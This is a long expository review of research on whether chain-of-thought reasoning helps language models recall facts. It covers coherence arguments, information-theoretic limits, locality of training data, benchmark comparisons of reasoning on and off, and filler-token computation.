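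For a coherent predictor, the probability of any answer to a question when answering directly equals its average probability across the predictor's own reasoning traces. Some traces would raise the probability of the right answer and others would lower it, but the changes would average to zero. Since each attempt draws a new trace, answers would follow the same distribution with and without reasoning, and reasoning would not change pass@k for any k. If reasoning systematically raises a model's accuracy, then its direct answer probabilities are not the average over its own reasoning.

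A rational reasoner's expected future belief equals its present belief, a general principle that statisticians call the martingale property. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies this principle to a language model that reads its own earlier answers. Reading them should not shift the model's beliefs in any systematic direction.

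The argument covers answers sampled at temperature 1, and greedy answers can behave differently. In the earlier example, a model gives 2018, the correct year, a probability of 0.30 and 2019 a probability of 0.45. Suppose that half of its reasoning traces raise the probability of 2018 to 0.55 and the other half lower it to 0.05. The average is still 0.30, so the model is coherent about 2018. But if it always gives its most probable answer, it will never answer 2018 without reasoning and will answer 2018 half the time after reasoning.

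Language models break the law of total probability. Potash asked seven recent models for the overall probability of an event, the probability of each intermediate possibility, and the probability of the event given each one, all in separate conversations. The average gap between the direct estimate and the one calculated from the parts ranged from 0.08 to 0.37 in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For probabilities near 50%, that is about 2 to 9 percentage points. Some of the gap was due to the wording of the questions, but in four models Potash detected gaps that persisted when the wording changed.

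Averaging over the parts came closer to the truth than the direct figure in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models could reason before every answer and were given the relevant records, so this tested coherence rather than recall. Still, it shows that going through intermediate steps does not necessarily make an incoherent model more accurate.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) studied how beliefs change during written reasoning. Six models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper, while a separate model judged from the text how strongly they believed each claim. The starting belief should not predict the change, but in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought set-ups, higher starting beliefs went with larger upward changes. The models tended to become surer of whatever they already leaned towards, and on forecasting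 questions this was associated with lower accuracy.

None of these were recall questions, and the measure would miss a shift of the same size at every starting belief. But both studies suggest that incoherence is common and can lead a model away from the truth as easily as towards it. Incoherence explains how reasoning can change a model's average accuracy, but not why accuracy on recall questions should go up.

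### A worked example

To use invented figures, suppose the model that gives 2018 a probability of 0.30 now writes before it answers. Half of its traces contain a true fact that helps, 30 percent contain only irrelevant text, and 20 percent contain a false fact.

| Content of the trace | Share of traces | Accuracy afterwards | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, helpful fact | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
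| Only irrelevant text | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| A false fact | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All traces | 1.00 | | 0.45 |

Accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.45, although the model has received no new information. The helpful facts add 0.50 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20, and the false ones subtract 0.20 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.05. A coherent predictor could not produce these figures, because the helpful traces alone contribute 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35, more than the direct probability of 0.30.

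The result depends on how often the model writes each kind of trace. If irrelevant traces stayed at 30 percent and the share of helpful ones fell below about 27 percent, reasoning would make the answers worse.

Even when written reasoning raises average accuracy, it can also turn many right answers into wrong ones. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B's answers on TriviaQA with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on changed a wrong answer into a right one on 11.74 percent of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 7.50 percent, for a net gain of about 4 percentage points.

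If the answers were sampled, some of those losses may be due to chance rather than reasoning. In the worked example, with one sample in each mode, the answer would be right without reasoning and wrong with it 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5 percent of the time, even though reasoning improves the odds on that question. Measuring the harm on a particular question takes several samples in each mode.

### "Answer now" and "think first" are different prompts

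Experiments do not compare the two sides of the equation exactly. To switch reasoning off in a Qwen3 model, the software inserts an empty reasoning block after the question. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, the model learned during training to respond directly after that block. The direct answer therefore has the probability P(a | q, empty block), where the empty block is one particular trace. This probability need not equal the average over all traces. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) use separate symbols for the average over traces and the direct probability.

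A model could be consistent in how it predicts text and still answer worse after an empty reasoning block, for instance because such blocks came before careless answers in its training data. So a gain from reasoning does not prove that the model is incoherent as a predictor of text. But if we treat the two answers as beliefs about Pennington, they conflict, because an empty block is no evidence about when she joined the Hall of Fame.

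The difference in prompts could also account for part of the measured gain. When Ma and Hewitt forced three models to leave the reasoning block empty, scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions fell by 6.9 points on average, and some of that fall could come from the models' lack of training with that format. Even with reasoning already on, telling four models to think step by step raised their scores by a further 0.8 points on average. Gekhman and colleagues control for this by keeping the model in reasoning mode and changing only the length of a meaningless trace.

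### The limit set by the weights

Whatever the prompt, writing cannot supply a fact that the model's weights hold no information about. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, state this as a mathematical bound. It applies to what they call *arbitrary facts*, which cannot be inferred from any general pattern, such as a particular person's birthday. Formally, a question about an arbitrary fact has m candidate answers, the correct answer A is equally likely to be any of them, and the answers to different questions are independent.

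Information about A can reach the model's final answer only along this chain:

A → trained model → transcript → final answer.

The facts influence a model's weights through its training data. After training, each token the model writes depends on the weights, the earlier text and chance, not directly on the facts. This is true whether the model writes one long chain of thought or makes many separate attempts and then compares them.

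Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when the two are independent. According to the data-processing inequality, a step in such a chain can preserve information or lose it, but cannot add any. Hence, for a given question,

I(A; final answer) ≤ I(A; transcript) ≤ I(A; model).

The last term is the information the weights hold about the answer. It is zero if the person's date of birth did not affect the result of training. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, explains that processing can make data easier to work with but cannot make up for missing data.

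A result known as Fano's inequality converts this limit into an error rate:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(A; model) + log 2) / log m.

A birthday has 365 possible values, ignoring leap years. If the weights hold no information about it, the error rate is at least 1 − log 2 / log 365, or about 0.88. The actual rate is higher, about 0.997, because a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. The bound is loose because its log 2 term allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and here there is almost none.

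Partial information raises the limit on accuracy. Picking out one day in 365 takes about 8.5 bits, and by the same formula a model needs at least 3.3 bits to be right half the time. Having that many bits doesn't guarantee that accuracy, since a model that knows only the month of birth has about 3.6 bits but guesses the day correctly about once in 30 attempts.

Few real questions have completely arbitrary answers. A person's name, for example, is often a clue to their birthplace. Zhao and colleagues extend the bound to such cases by replacing the assumption that all answers are equally likely with the actual uncertainty about the answer. If one answer is far more likely than the rest, the bound rules out very little.

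If a fact is arbitrary, meaning independent of all other facts, a model cannot infer it from them. So if a model recalls such facts more accurately after reasoning, it must have made better use of what its weights already held about the answer itself. Birthdays are therefore a better test of retrieval than birthplaces, which a model can sometimes infer from related facts.

### Stored but hard to extract

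The bound limits the accuracy that any procedure could get from the weights, and a direct answer may be far less accurate. If the weights fully determine someone's birthday, I(A; model) equals log m and the lower limit on the error rate drops below zero. The bound then allows an error rate of zero, but the model may still answer wrongly when it replies at once.

Zhao and colleagues call a question *information-limited* for a model if the model's weights hold little information about the answer, which more reasoning alone cannot fix. They call it *compute-limited* if the information is there but the model fails to extract or use it, in which case more reasoning can help.

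GPT-5-mini's results on BrowseComp-Plus, a test that asks for hard-to-find information, illustrate this. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. The test without search is a clear example of an information-limited task. The gain with search is weaker evidence about recall, because the tool supplied outside documents and the question here is whether reasoning can extract facts already in the weights.

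Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered a much larger share of encoded facts than of facts the models had not encoded, as would be expected if many recall failures are compute-limited. The bound cannot confirm this explanation, since nobody can calculate I(A; model) for a real language model. The result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning brought no consistent improvement across 14 models. They were mainly comparing longer reasoning with shorter, and they note that some reasoning can still be better than none.

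Mutual information has no place for the idea that a fact is hard to extract, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that drops this assumption. Their observer can use only a limited set V of prediction rules. H(Y | X) under V is the lowest average surprise, measured as negative log-probability, that any of these rules achieves when it predicts Y from X. H(Y) under V is the lowest that any of them achieves without X. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

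I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing X can increase it. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the original from the encrypted version, so both contain the same mutual information about, for example, the message's topic. But a human reader can learn the topic from the original and practically nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message therefore increases the usable information without increasing the mutual information.

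Later work makes the same distinction. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and a learning algorithm. The rules and the algorithm already determine the result of training, so an observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from it, but a real observer, with limited computing power, gains a great deal.

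For recall, V would be whatever a model can work out when it answers immediately. A model can have a fact in its weights and still be unable to retrieve it under that limit. A trace could make the fact retrievable by spreading the work over many forward passes or by changing the text that the last few passes take as input. This is an analogy, since Xu and colleagues did not study reasoning traces, and it can't be used to predict which traces will help.

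They also assume that the observer can ignore X, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. This assumption fails for language models, which may be unable to ignore what they have written. In the worked example, a false fact cut accuracy from 0.30 to 0.05, whereas a model that could ignore it would have stayed at 0.30.

### Learning from local pieces of text

Why would intermediate steps make an answer easier to reach? Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to the way training text is organized. Most documents cover a few closely related topics. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe the climate of the capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital will probably do better if it writes "the capital of France is Paris"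 first, because it can then rely on two connections that it has often seen. In symbols, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(B | A) × P(C | B),

with the sum running over the possible values of B.

They prove a simple version of this for a chain of variables in which each depends on the one before. The learner sees only neighbouring pairs, and its training objective also pulls its predictions towards equal probabilities. When it directly predicts one variable from another that it has never seen alongside it, only this pull affects the prediction, so every value gets the same probability. If it works through the variables in between, its average prediction falls between equal probabilities and the true ones, so it is less biased.

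To see whether real transformers behave this way, Prystawski and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on ten artificial worlds. Each world had 100 variables with values of 0 or 1, some of which influenced others. A training text listed the values of a few variables from the same neighbourhood, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together. The models then had to predict one member of each pair from the other. They did this in four ways:

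- directly;
- after generating values for the variables that connect the pair;
- after generating values for variables of their own choosing;
- after generating values for the same number of irrelevant variables.

Models trained on local neighbourhoods predicted one variable from another much better when they first went through the variables connecting the two. They did about as well when they chose the steps themselves, and in about 70 percent of cases their choices blocked every path of influence between the pair. Irrelevant steps also gave the models extra forward passes but did not help, so the benefit in these small models came from the content of the steps.

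The benefit of writing steps first depended on the training text. It was small when each text included nearly all the variables. When the variables that appeared together were not the ones that influenced each other, the models learned no reliable connections to build on. When the models failed, they tended to answer from how common each value was overall and ignore the clue they had been given.

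These models were incoherent, in that their direct predictions disagreed with the average over their own intermediate steps. Training never included the direct connection, so nothing corrected the disagreement.

The locality account explains why reasoning helps with a question about the climate of France's capital better than it explains why reasoning helps with pure recall. When two variables had appeared together in the local training texts, direct predictions were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004, and intermediate steps were unnecessary. A recall question concerns such a pair, since at least one training document presumably states the fact. If locality were the only reason reasoning helped, then, it should do little for facts the model has encoded.

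The account might extend to rare facts. If a name and a date appear together only once or twice, but each often appears with some third thing, the direct connection could be weak and the indirect one strong. The main results do not test this, because they cover only pairs that never appeared together.

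## How much reasoning changes answers to recall questions

In 2024 the evidence suggested that writing out reasoning before answering did little to improve answers to factual questions. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct-answer prompt on the same model and test. The chain-of-thought prompt raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 56.1 with the direct-answer prompt.

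They also ran 14 models on 20 tests themselves, with these average scores in percent:

| Kind of test | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Mathematics explains much of the gain of about four points on knowledge tests. These tests include MMLU and MMLU Pro, two broad exams with many questions that need calculation. Sprague and colleagues separated the questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's output. These questions accounted for as much as 95 percent of the gain on MMLU. On the other questions, accuracy was almost the same with and without a chain of thought.

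This is weak evidence about recall, though it is good evidence about prompting on exams. All four knowledge tests were multiple choice, so the model only had to pick out the correct answer. If reasoning mainly helps a model produce an answer that it would recognise anyway, a multiple-choice test will not measure most of the benefit. The models also reasoned only because a prompt told them to, and the literature survey left out models fine-tuned to write chains of thought. Sprague and colleagues suggested that such models might do better.

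### The same questions with reasoning on and off

Later studies asked for short answers from memory and used models trained to reason. In the largest comparison, Gekhman and colleagues asked their three hybrid models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, sampling up to 100 answers per question with reasoning on and up to 100 with it off. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests.

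With reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 to 27.9 percent on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7 to 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions. The scores with reasoning come from a separate analysis that left out 25 questions from the first test and 39 from the second. Counting all of those as wrong on every attempt would lower the scores only to about 27.2 and 54.7 percent.

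The gains were often larger at high values of k. On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values. This matters because reasoning could raise accuracy in two ways. It could make the model more likely to give a correct answer that it already gives fairly often, or it could bring up one that the model would otherwise almost never give.

Here are two invented cases, in which p is the chance of a correct answer on each attempt and pass@k is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k:

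| Effect of reasoning on p | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.05 to 0.30 | 25 points | Less than 1 point |
| From 0.0001 to 0.05 | 5 points | 98 points |

In the first case, the model would almost certainly find the answer in 100 direct attempts, so the advantage of reasoning disappears. In the second, 100 direct attempts would nearly always fail. A gap that persists or widens as k grows therefore means that some questions resemble the second case. Studies of reinforcement learning in mathematics and code have usually found instead that gains at small k vanish at large k.

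Whether an answer is "unreachable" depends on the number of attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears at least once in about 10 percent of runs of 100 attempts and in 63 percent of runs of 1,000. The experiment shows that reasoning helps with answers that a model gives directly less than about once in a hundred attempts, but not that the model could never give them directly.

The sampling settings may also have widened the gap for Qwen3-32B. Top-p sampling restricts each draw to the most probable tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a threshold. Gekhman and colleagues used the developer's recommended thresholds for Qwen, 0.95 with reasoning on and 0.8 with it off. At 0.8, a direct answer that begins with an improbable token can never appear, however many samples the researchers draw, so this cut-off could explain some of Qwen's large gap at high k. For Gemini-2.5-Flash,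 both modes used a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.95, so its results are better evidence that reasoning itself makes rare answers reachable.

### Do stronger models benefit less?

Gekhman and colleagues summarise each pair of pass@k curves in one number, Ω. For every k they first calculate the improvement relative to the score without reasoning:

d(k) = (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without.

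They then average these values from k = 1 to k = N, giving each one a weight equal to k:

Ω(N) = Σ k × d(k) / Σ k.

If reasoning raised pass@k from 0.40 to 0.50 at every k, Ω would be 0.25, or 25 percent. The weights favour large k because Ω is meant to measure which answers a model can reach at all. With N = 100, the values of k above 50 carry about three-quarters of the weight, and the single-attempt result carries almost none.

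Ω fell as the models' accuracy rose. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that stronger models already make better use of their stored knowledge, which leaves less for reasoning to recover. That is plausible, but some of the fall comes from how Ω is calculated. A model that scores 0.80 without reasoning can improve by at most 25 percent, while one that scores 0.30 could more than triple its score.

A comparison between benchmarks can reverse depending on whether gains are measured in relative or absolute terms. Ω was higher on SimpleQA Verified than on EntityQuestions for all the models. Gemini-2.5-Flash's single-attempt score also rose more on SimpleQA Verified in relative terms, by about 35 percent compared with 25 percent on EntityQuestions. In percentage points, it rose more on EntityQuestions, by about 11 compared with 7.

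Wang and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, and their results help to separate these effects. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures and show the share of wrong direct answers that became right with reasoning, and the share of right direct answers that became wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Parameters | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
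|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7 | 31.6 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 billion | 39.8 | 46.1 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 billion | 52.2 | 56.4 | 25 | 14 |
| 14 billion | 59.1 | 62.8 | 26 | 11 |
| 32 billion | 61.2 | 65.1 | 26 | 10 |

The net gain from reasoning shrank from about seven points to four as the models grew, because the bigger models had fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose. Reasoning corrected a larger share of the bigger models' errors and turned a smaller share of their correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, but on these figures reasoning did not become less effective as the models grew.

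Reasoning also helps little when a model has stored too few of the facts it needs. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have stored very few of the answers to SimpleQA Verified, and reasoning raised their scores only from 3.8 to 4.1 percent and from 4.1 to 4.6 percent, or by three to five questions out of 1,000. The benefit may therefore be largest for models that have stored many facts but often fail to retrieve them.

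### Complex questions gained no more than simple ones

Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that the 97 complex questions in SimpleQA Verified gained more from reasoning than the others. Questions with several steps should gain most if reasoning helps mainly by breaking questions into steps.

For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the 95 percent confidence interval for Ω on complex questions included zero, so reasoning may not have helped with them. But the intervals were wide because there were so few questions. The complex and simple questions also asked about different facts, which may have been harder or easier to recall for reasons unrelated to complexity. A cleaner test would ask for the same fact in both a simple and a complex question.

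Wang and colleagues' results suggest the same thing and come from far more questions. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's score on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, by 2.8 points and Qwen3-8B's by 2.7. On TriviaQA, where most questions need one fact, the same models gained 6.3 and 4.2 points. These tests differ in much more than the number of steps, so neither comparison is conclusive. Still, both make it unlikely that the gains come from a few multi-step questions in the recall tests.

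### A prompt adds little to reasoning that is already on

Ma and Hewitt asked whether reasoning models, which learn to reason largely on mathematics and code, also reason well about facts. They compared answers given with an empty reasoning block, with the usual reasoning, and with reasoning plus a cue to "think step-by-step". A second language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted one answer from each response, so the tested model could not get credit by listing several guesses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

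| Model | Test | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Natural Questions | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
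| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | Not tested | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | Not tested | 57.0 | 58.1 |

Reasoning raised the TriviaQA scores of GPT-OSS-20B and Olmo-3-7B-Think by about 14 to 15 points, much more than it raised any Qwen3 model's score. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained less than one point. Its size alone cannot explain this, because the smallest Qwen3 model has about as many parameters and gained seven. The gain probably also depends on how a model learned to reason and how well it learned to answer without reasoning.

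The cue raised every model's score on both tests, but never by more than 1.3 points. The improvement was statistically significant for three models on TriviaQA but only for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the cue slightly lowered the scores of three models and raised GPT-5.2's. Ma and Hewitt infer that the models' default reasoning is closer to its best in mathematics than in recall. The effect is so small that it supports only a modest version of this claim.

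The mathematics scores also suggest that an empty reasoning block does not always stop a model from reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 65.5 percent of the problems with an empty block and 64.9 percent with its usual reasoning. A model this small is unlikely to solve competition problems without any working, so it probably wrote the working as part of its answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that six models often kept writing out inferences when thinking was off, more so for open-ended questions than for multiple-choice or true-or-false ones. Recall tests ask open-ended questions. If some "direct" answers on them contain a little reasoning, the studies underestimate how much reasoning helps.

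### Training on trivia improves recall, but not visibly the reasoning

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each training question eight times, writing a reasoning trace and an answer each time. An exact answer earned a reward of 1, and a response that contained the correct answer along with other text earned 0.5, regardless of what the trace said. Training then made attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

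On new questions from TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. It also rose on tests the model had not trained on, from 30.7 to 34.9 percent on Natural Questions and from 25.5 to 27.6 percent on HotpotQA. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, was not statistically significant. When only exact matches counted as correct, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5 to 63.6 percent, but much of that gain must come from better formatting, since the reward favoured exact answers.

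For comparison, Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned the original model on its own reasoning traces that had led to correct answers. This raised accuracy on TriviaQA only to 63.8 percent. The larger gain from reinforcement learning suggests that it helps to keep sampling new attempts during training and to penalise the bad ones.

Ma and Hewitt could not see a consistent improvement in the model's reasoning after training, such as more related facts. The traces grew slightly, from an average of 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA. In many of the questions that the model got right only after training, it simply gave the right answer earlier in the trace. For example, when asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then settled on an invented "Abdul Hamid". After training, its whole trace consisted of the correct answer, Rudyard Kipling.

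After training, TriviaQA traces averaged 55 tokens when the answer was right and 227 when it was wrong. A model may write more when it has trouble retrieving the answer, so this difference doesn't show that length causes errors.

If the correct name now comes first in the Kipling example, training may have improved the model's direct recall instead of its reasoning. Ma and Hewitt regard these as two ends of a spectrum and do not try to separate them. They do not report a score for the trained model with reasoning switched off, which would have helped to distinguish the two.

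### Better recall with no reasoning at all

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recall facts without reasoning. They used three ordinary instruction-following models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each had to reply with a single short answer. A larger language model judged the answers, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

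They also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, a step that Ma and Hewitt do not describe. The training could therefore not improve the scores by teaching the models the answers. These are the percentages correct before and after it:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
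| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain over all twelve results is 27 percent, or about 36 percent without SimpleQA. Two of the three models got slightly worse on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reward, since training has almost nothing to reinforce if a model almost never answers correctly.

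Some of the measured gain may have come from answers becoming easier to grade. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The judging model never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers from before training and only 5 from after. Correct answers therefore rose from 45 to 59 by the model's count, but from 56 to 64 by the human count. Yang and colleagues cite the same check as evidence that the models had not learned to exploit the judge. That may be right, but wrongly rejecting more of the earlier answers would still exaggerate the improvement. The samples are too small to estimate by how much.

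Asking the untrained models to think step by step helped on some combinations of model and test but not others, and never nearly as much as the training did. This agrees with what Sprague and colleagues found for prompted reasoning. The result is weaker evidence about hybrid models, which learned in training to write a reasoning trace before the answer whenever reasoning is switched on.

### What counts as an unreachable fact

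Yang and colleagues also sampled each model 128 times per question before training to measure how often it gave the correct answer. They looked at questions from the Natural Questions dataset that the models had at first got wrong with greedy decoding. Training fixed about 52 percent of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6 to 13 percent of those with none.

After training, the models answered those last questions correctly without reasoning first, even though the training had never included the facts. Some of these answers may not have been very rare before training, since an answer with a probability of 2 percent will be missing from 128 samples about 8 percent of the time. Others may be lucky guesses by a model that had learned to guess better. Even so, the result makes it risky to conclude from 100 failed direct attempts that a model can recall a fact only by writing first.

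Such questions were also the most useful for training. Those a model never got right in 128 attempts made up about 18 percent of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83 percent of the full improvement. During training, the models kept sampling new answers and occasionally produced a correct one, and the reward for it made that answer more likely.

With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the untrained models did with 16 or 32, but the gap had narrowed substantially by 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly moved correct answers from the bottom of the models' distributions to the top and did not add new facts.

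That seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues, who found that the advantage of reasoning often grew with k. Both results can be true. Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 100 samples, and their gap might also have narrowed by 256 or 1,000. They also used different models and harder questions. On SimpleQA, where reasoning gave some of its largest relative gains, direct-answer training failed for two of the three models.

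Reasoning lets a model with fixed weights give some correct answers that it fails to give in 100 attempts at answering directly. This supports a limited form of the claim that reasoning reaches otherwise unreachable answers, and it fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that reasoning recovers mostly facts that a model has encoded. But it does not show that recalling these facts requires reasoning. A hybrid model may have had less training in answering directly, and more of that training might let it give many of the same answers without reasoning.

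A direct test would train a hybrid model's direct answers as Yang and colleagues did, then compare the two modes again at several hundred samples. None of these studies ran that test. If the training closed the gap between the modes, the benefit of reasoning would look like a remedy for poorly trained direct recall. Any remaining gap would be a benefit of written reasoning that this training could not replace.

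### Newer models

DeepSeek (2026) released its V4 models on 24 April with three settings: no thinking, high and maximum. The scores that NVIDIA lists for them, in percent correct on a single attempt, show that the gap was still large in spring 2026:

| Model | Test | No thinking | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | SimpleQA Verified | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| V4-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
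| V4-Flash | Chinese-SimpleQA | 71.5 | 73.2 | 78.9 |
| V4-Pro | Chinese-SimpleQA | 75.8 | 77.7 | 84.4 |

V4-Pro is larger than V4-Flash, and without thinking it answered more SimpleQA Verified questions correctly than Gemini-2.5-Flash did with thinking. Maximum thinking still raised V4-Pro's score by 12.9 points, slightly more than V4-Flash's gain of 11.0. V4-Flash had the larger relative gain, 48 percent compared with 29 percent for V4-Pro, as one would expect from Ω.

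V4-Pro's gap depends heavily on the setting. At the high setting the model gained only 1.2 points on SimpleQA Verified, so a study that tested only that setting would have found that reasoning hardly matters. The jump at the maximum setting is harder to explain, since longer thinking often adds little on factual questions. The scores alone do not show whether the extra length made the difference or whether the model used the additional tokens differently, for instance to check several candidate answers.

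The available scores for models released in the second half of 2026 do not show how much reasoning changes answers to recall questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall across professional subjects, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 percent correct at its maximum effort setting and 67 percent at "xhigh". Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66 percent at "xhigh". These figures compare different amounts of reasoning, and the small difference between Fable's two settings does not show how it would score with none.

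It is therefore unknown whether the gap has narrowed in the newest models. Testing the same model with reasoning on and off, at both one attempt and several hundred, would show whether it has. Even then, a smaller gap could mean either that reasoning recovers fewer correct answers or that developers have trained models to answer better without it.

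## Extra tokens as additional computation

Every token a model writes, even a meaningless one, adds computation, and this alone might help the model recall a fact. Gekhman and colleagues call this the *computational buffer* hypothesis. It predicts that enough meaningless text, known as filler, should also improve recall.

### More width, but no more depth

Inside a transformer, information moves forward through the text and from lower layers to higher ones, never the reverse. In a network with 60 layers, a calculation can pass through at most 60 layers in sequence, no matter how many dots follow the question. But the dots give every layer more positions at which to compute, and later positions can use the results.

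Writing out a result gets around the limit. The model picks a word using its top layer, the word enters the bottom layer at the next position, and the network can process it through all 60 layers again. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) calls the amount of parallel computation *width* and the amount of sequential computation *depth*. M filler tokens add M positions to the width but leave the depth at L, the number of layers, while M written tokens add the same width and can also raise the depth to roughly M × L. For 100 tokens and 60 layers, that is roughly 6,000 sequential steps instead of 60.

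*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes the limit using complexity theory. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those solvable in a fixed number of parallel steps. Adding filler doesn't let it solve problems outside that class unless the amount of filler grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. With a long enough chain of thought, it can solve problems outside the class, such as finding the final order of a set of items after a long series of shuffles.

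Filler can still help with problems inside the class. Pfau and colleagues use 3SUM as an example, where a model gets a list of short strings of digits and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit. Sums wrap around at 10, so 2, 3 and 5 add up to zero. A list of 12 strings has 220 possible triples, and attention is better suited to comparing pairs. Each filler dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third string brings that sum to zero.

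Recall may not need much depth, since the look-up that Geva and colleagues traced takes a single pass. Extra positions could let the network repeat parts of this look-up with different mixtures of the question's words, and the last position could then combine the results. Nobody has shown that this happens when a model recalls a fact it would otherwise miss. If this added width explains why written reasoning helps, a fixed, meaningless text should help almost as much.

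### Early models had to learn to use filler

Pfau and colleagues, citing Lanham and colleagues among others, report that the 2023 commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with direct answers on common question-answering and mathematics tests. To find out whether transformers could use filler, they trained a small one, with 34 million parameters, on 3SUM. It solved the problem perfectly with dots as filler but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

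The small model learned to use the dots only when its training data included worked solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs, because these solutions follow the same parallel method that the model can carry out over the dots. It did not learn the method from solutions in which each step depended on earlier results. Most human reasoning is step-by-step in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

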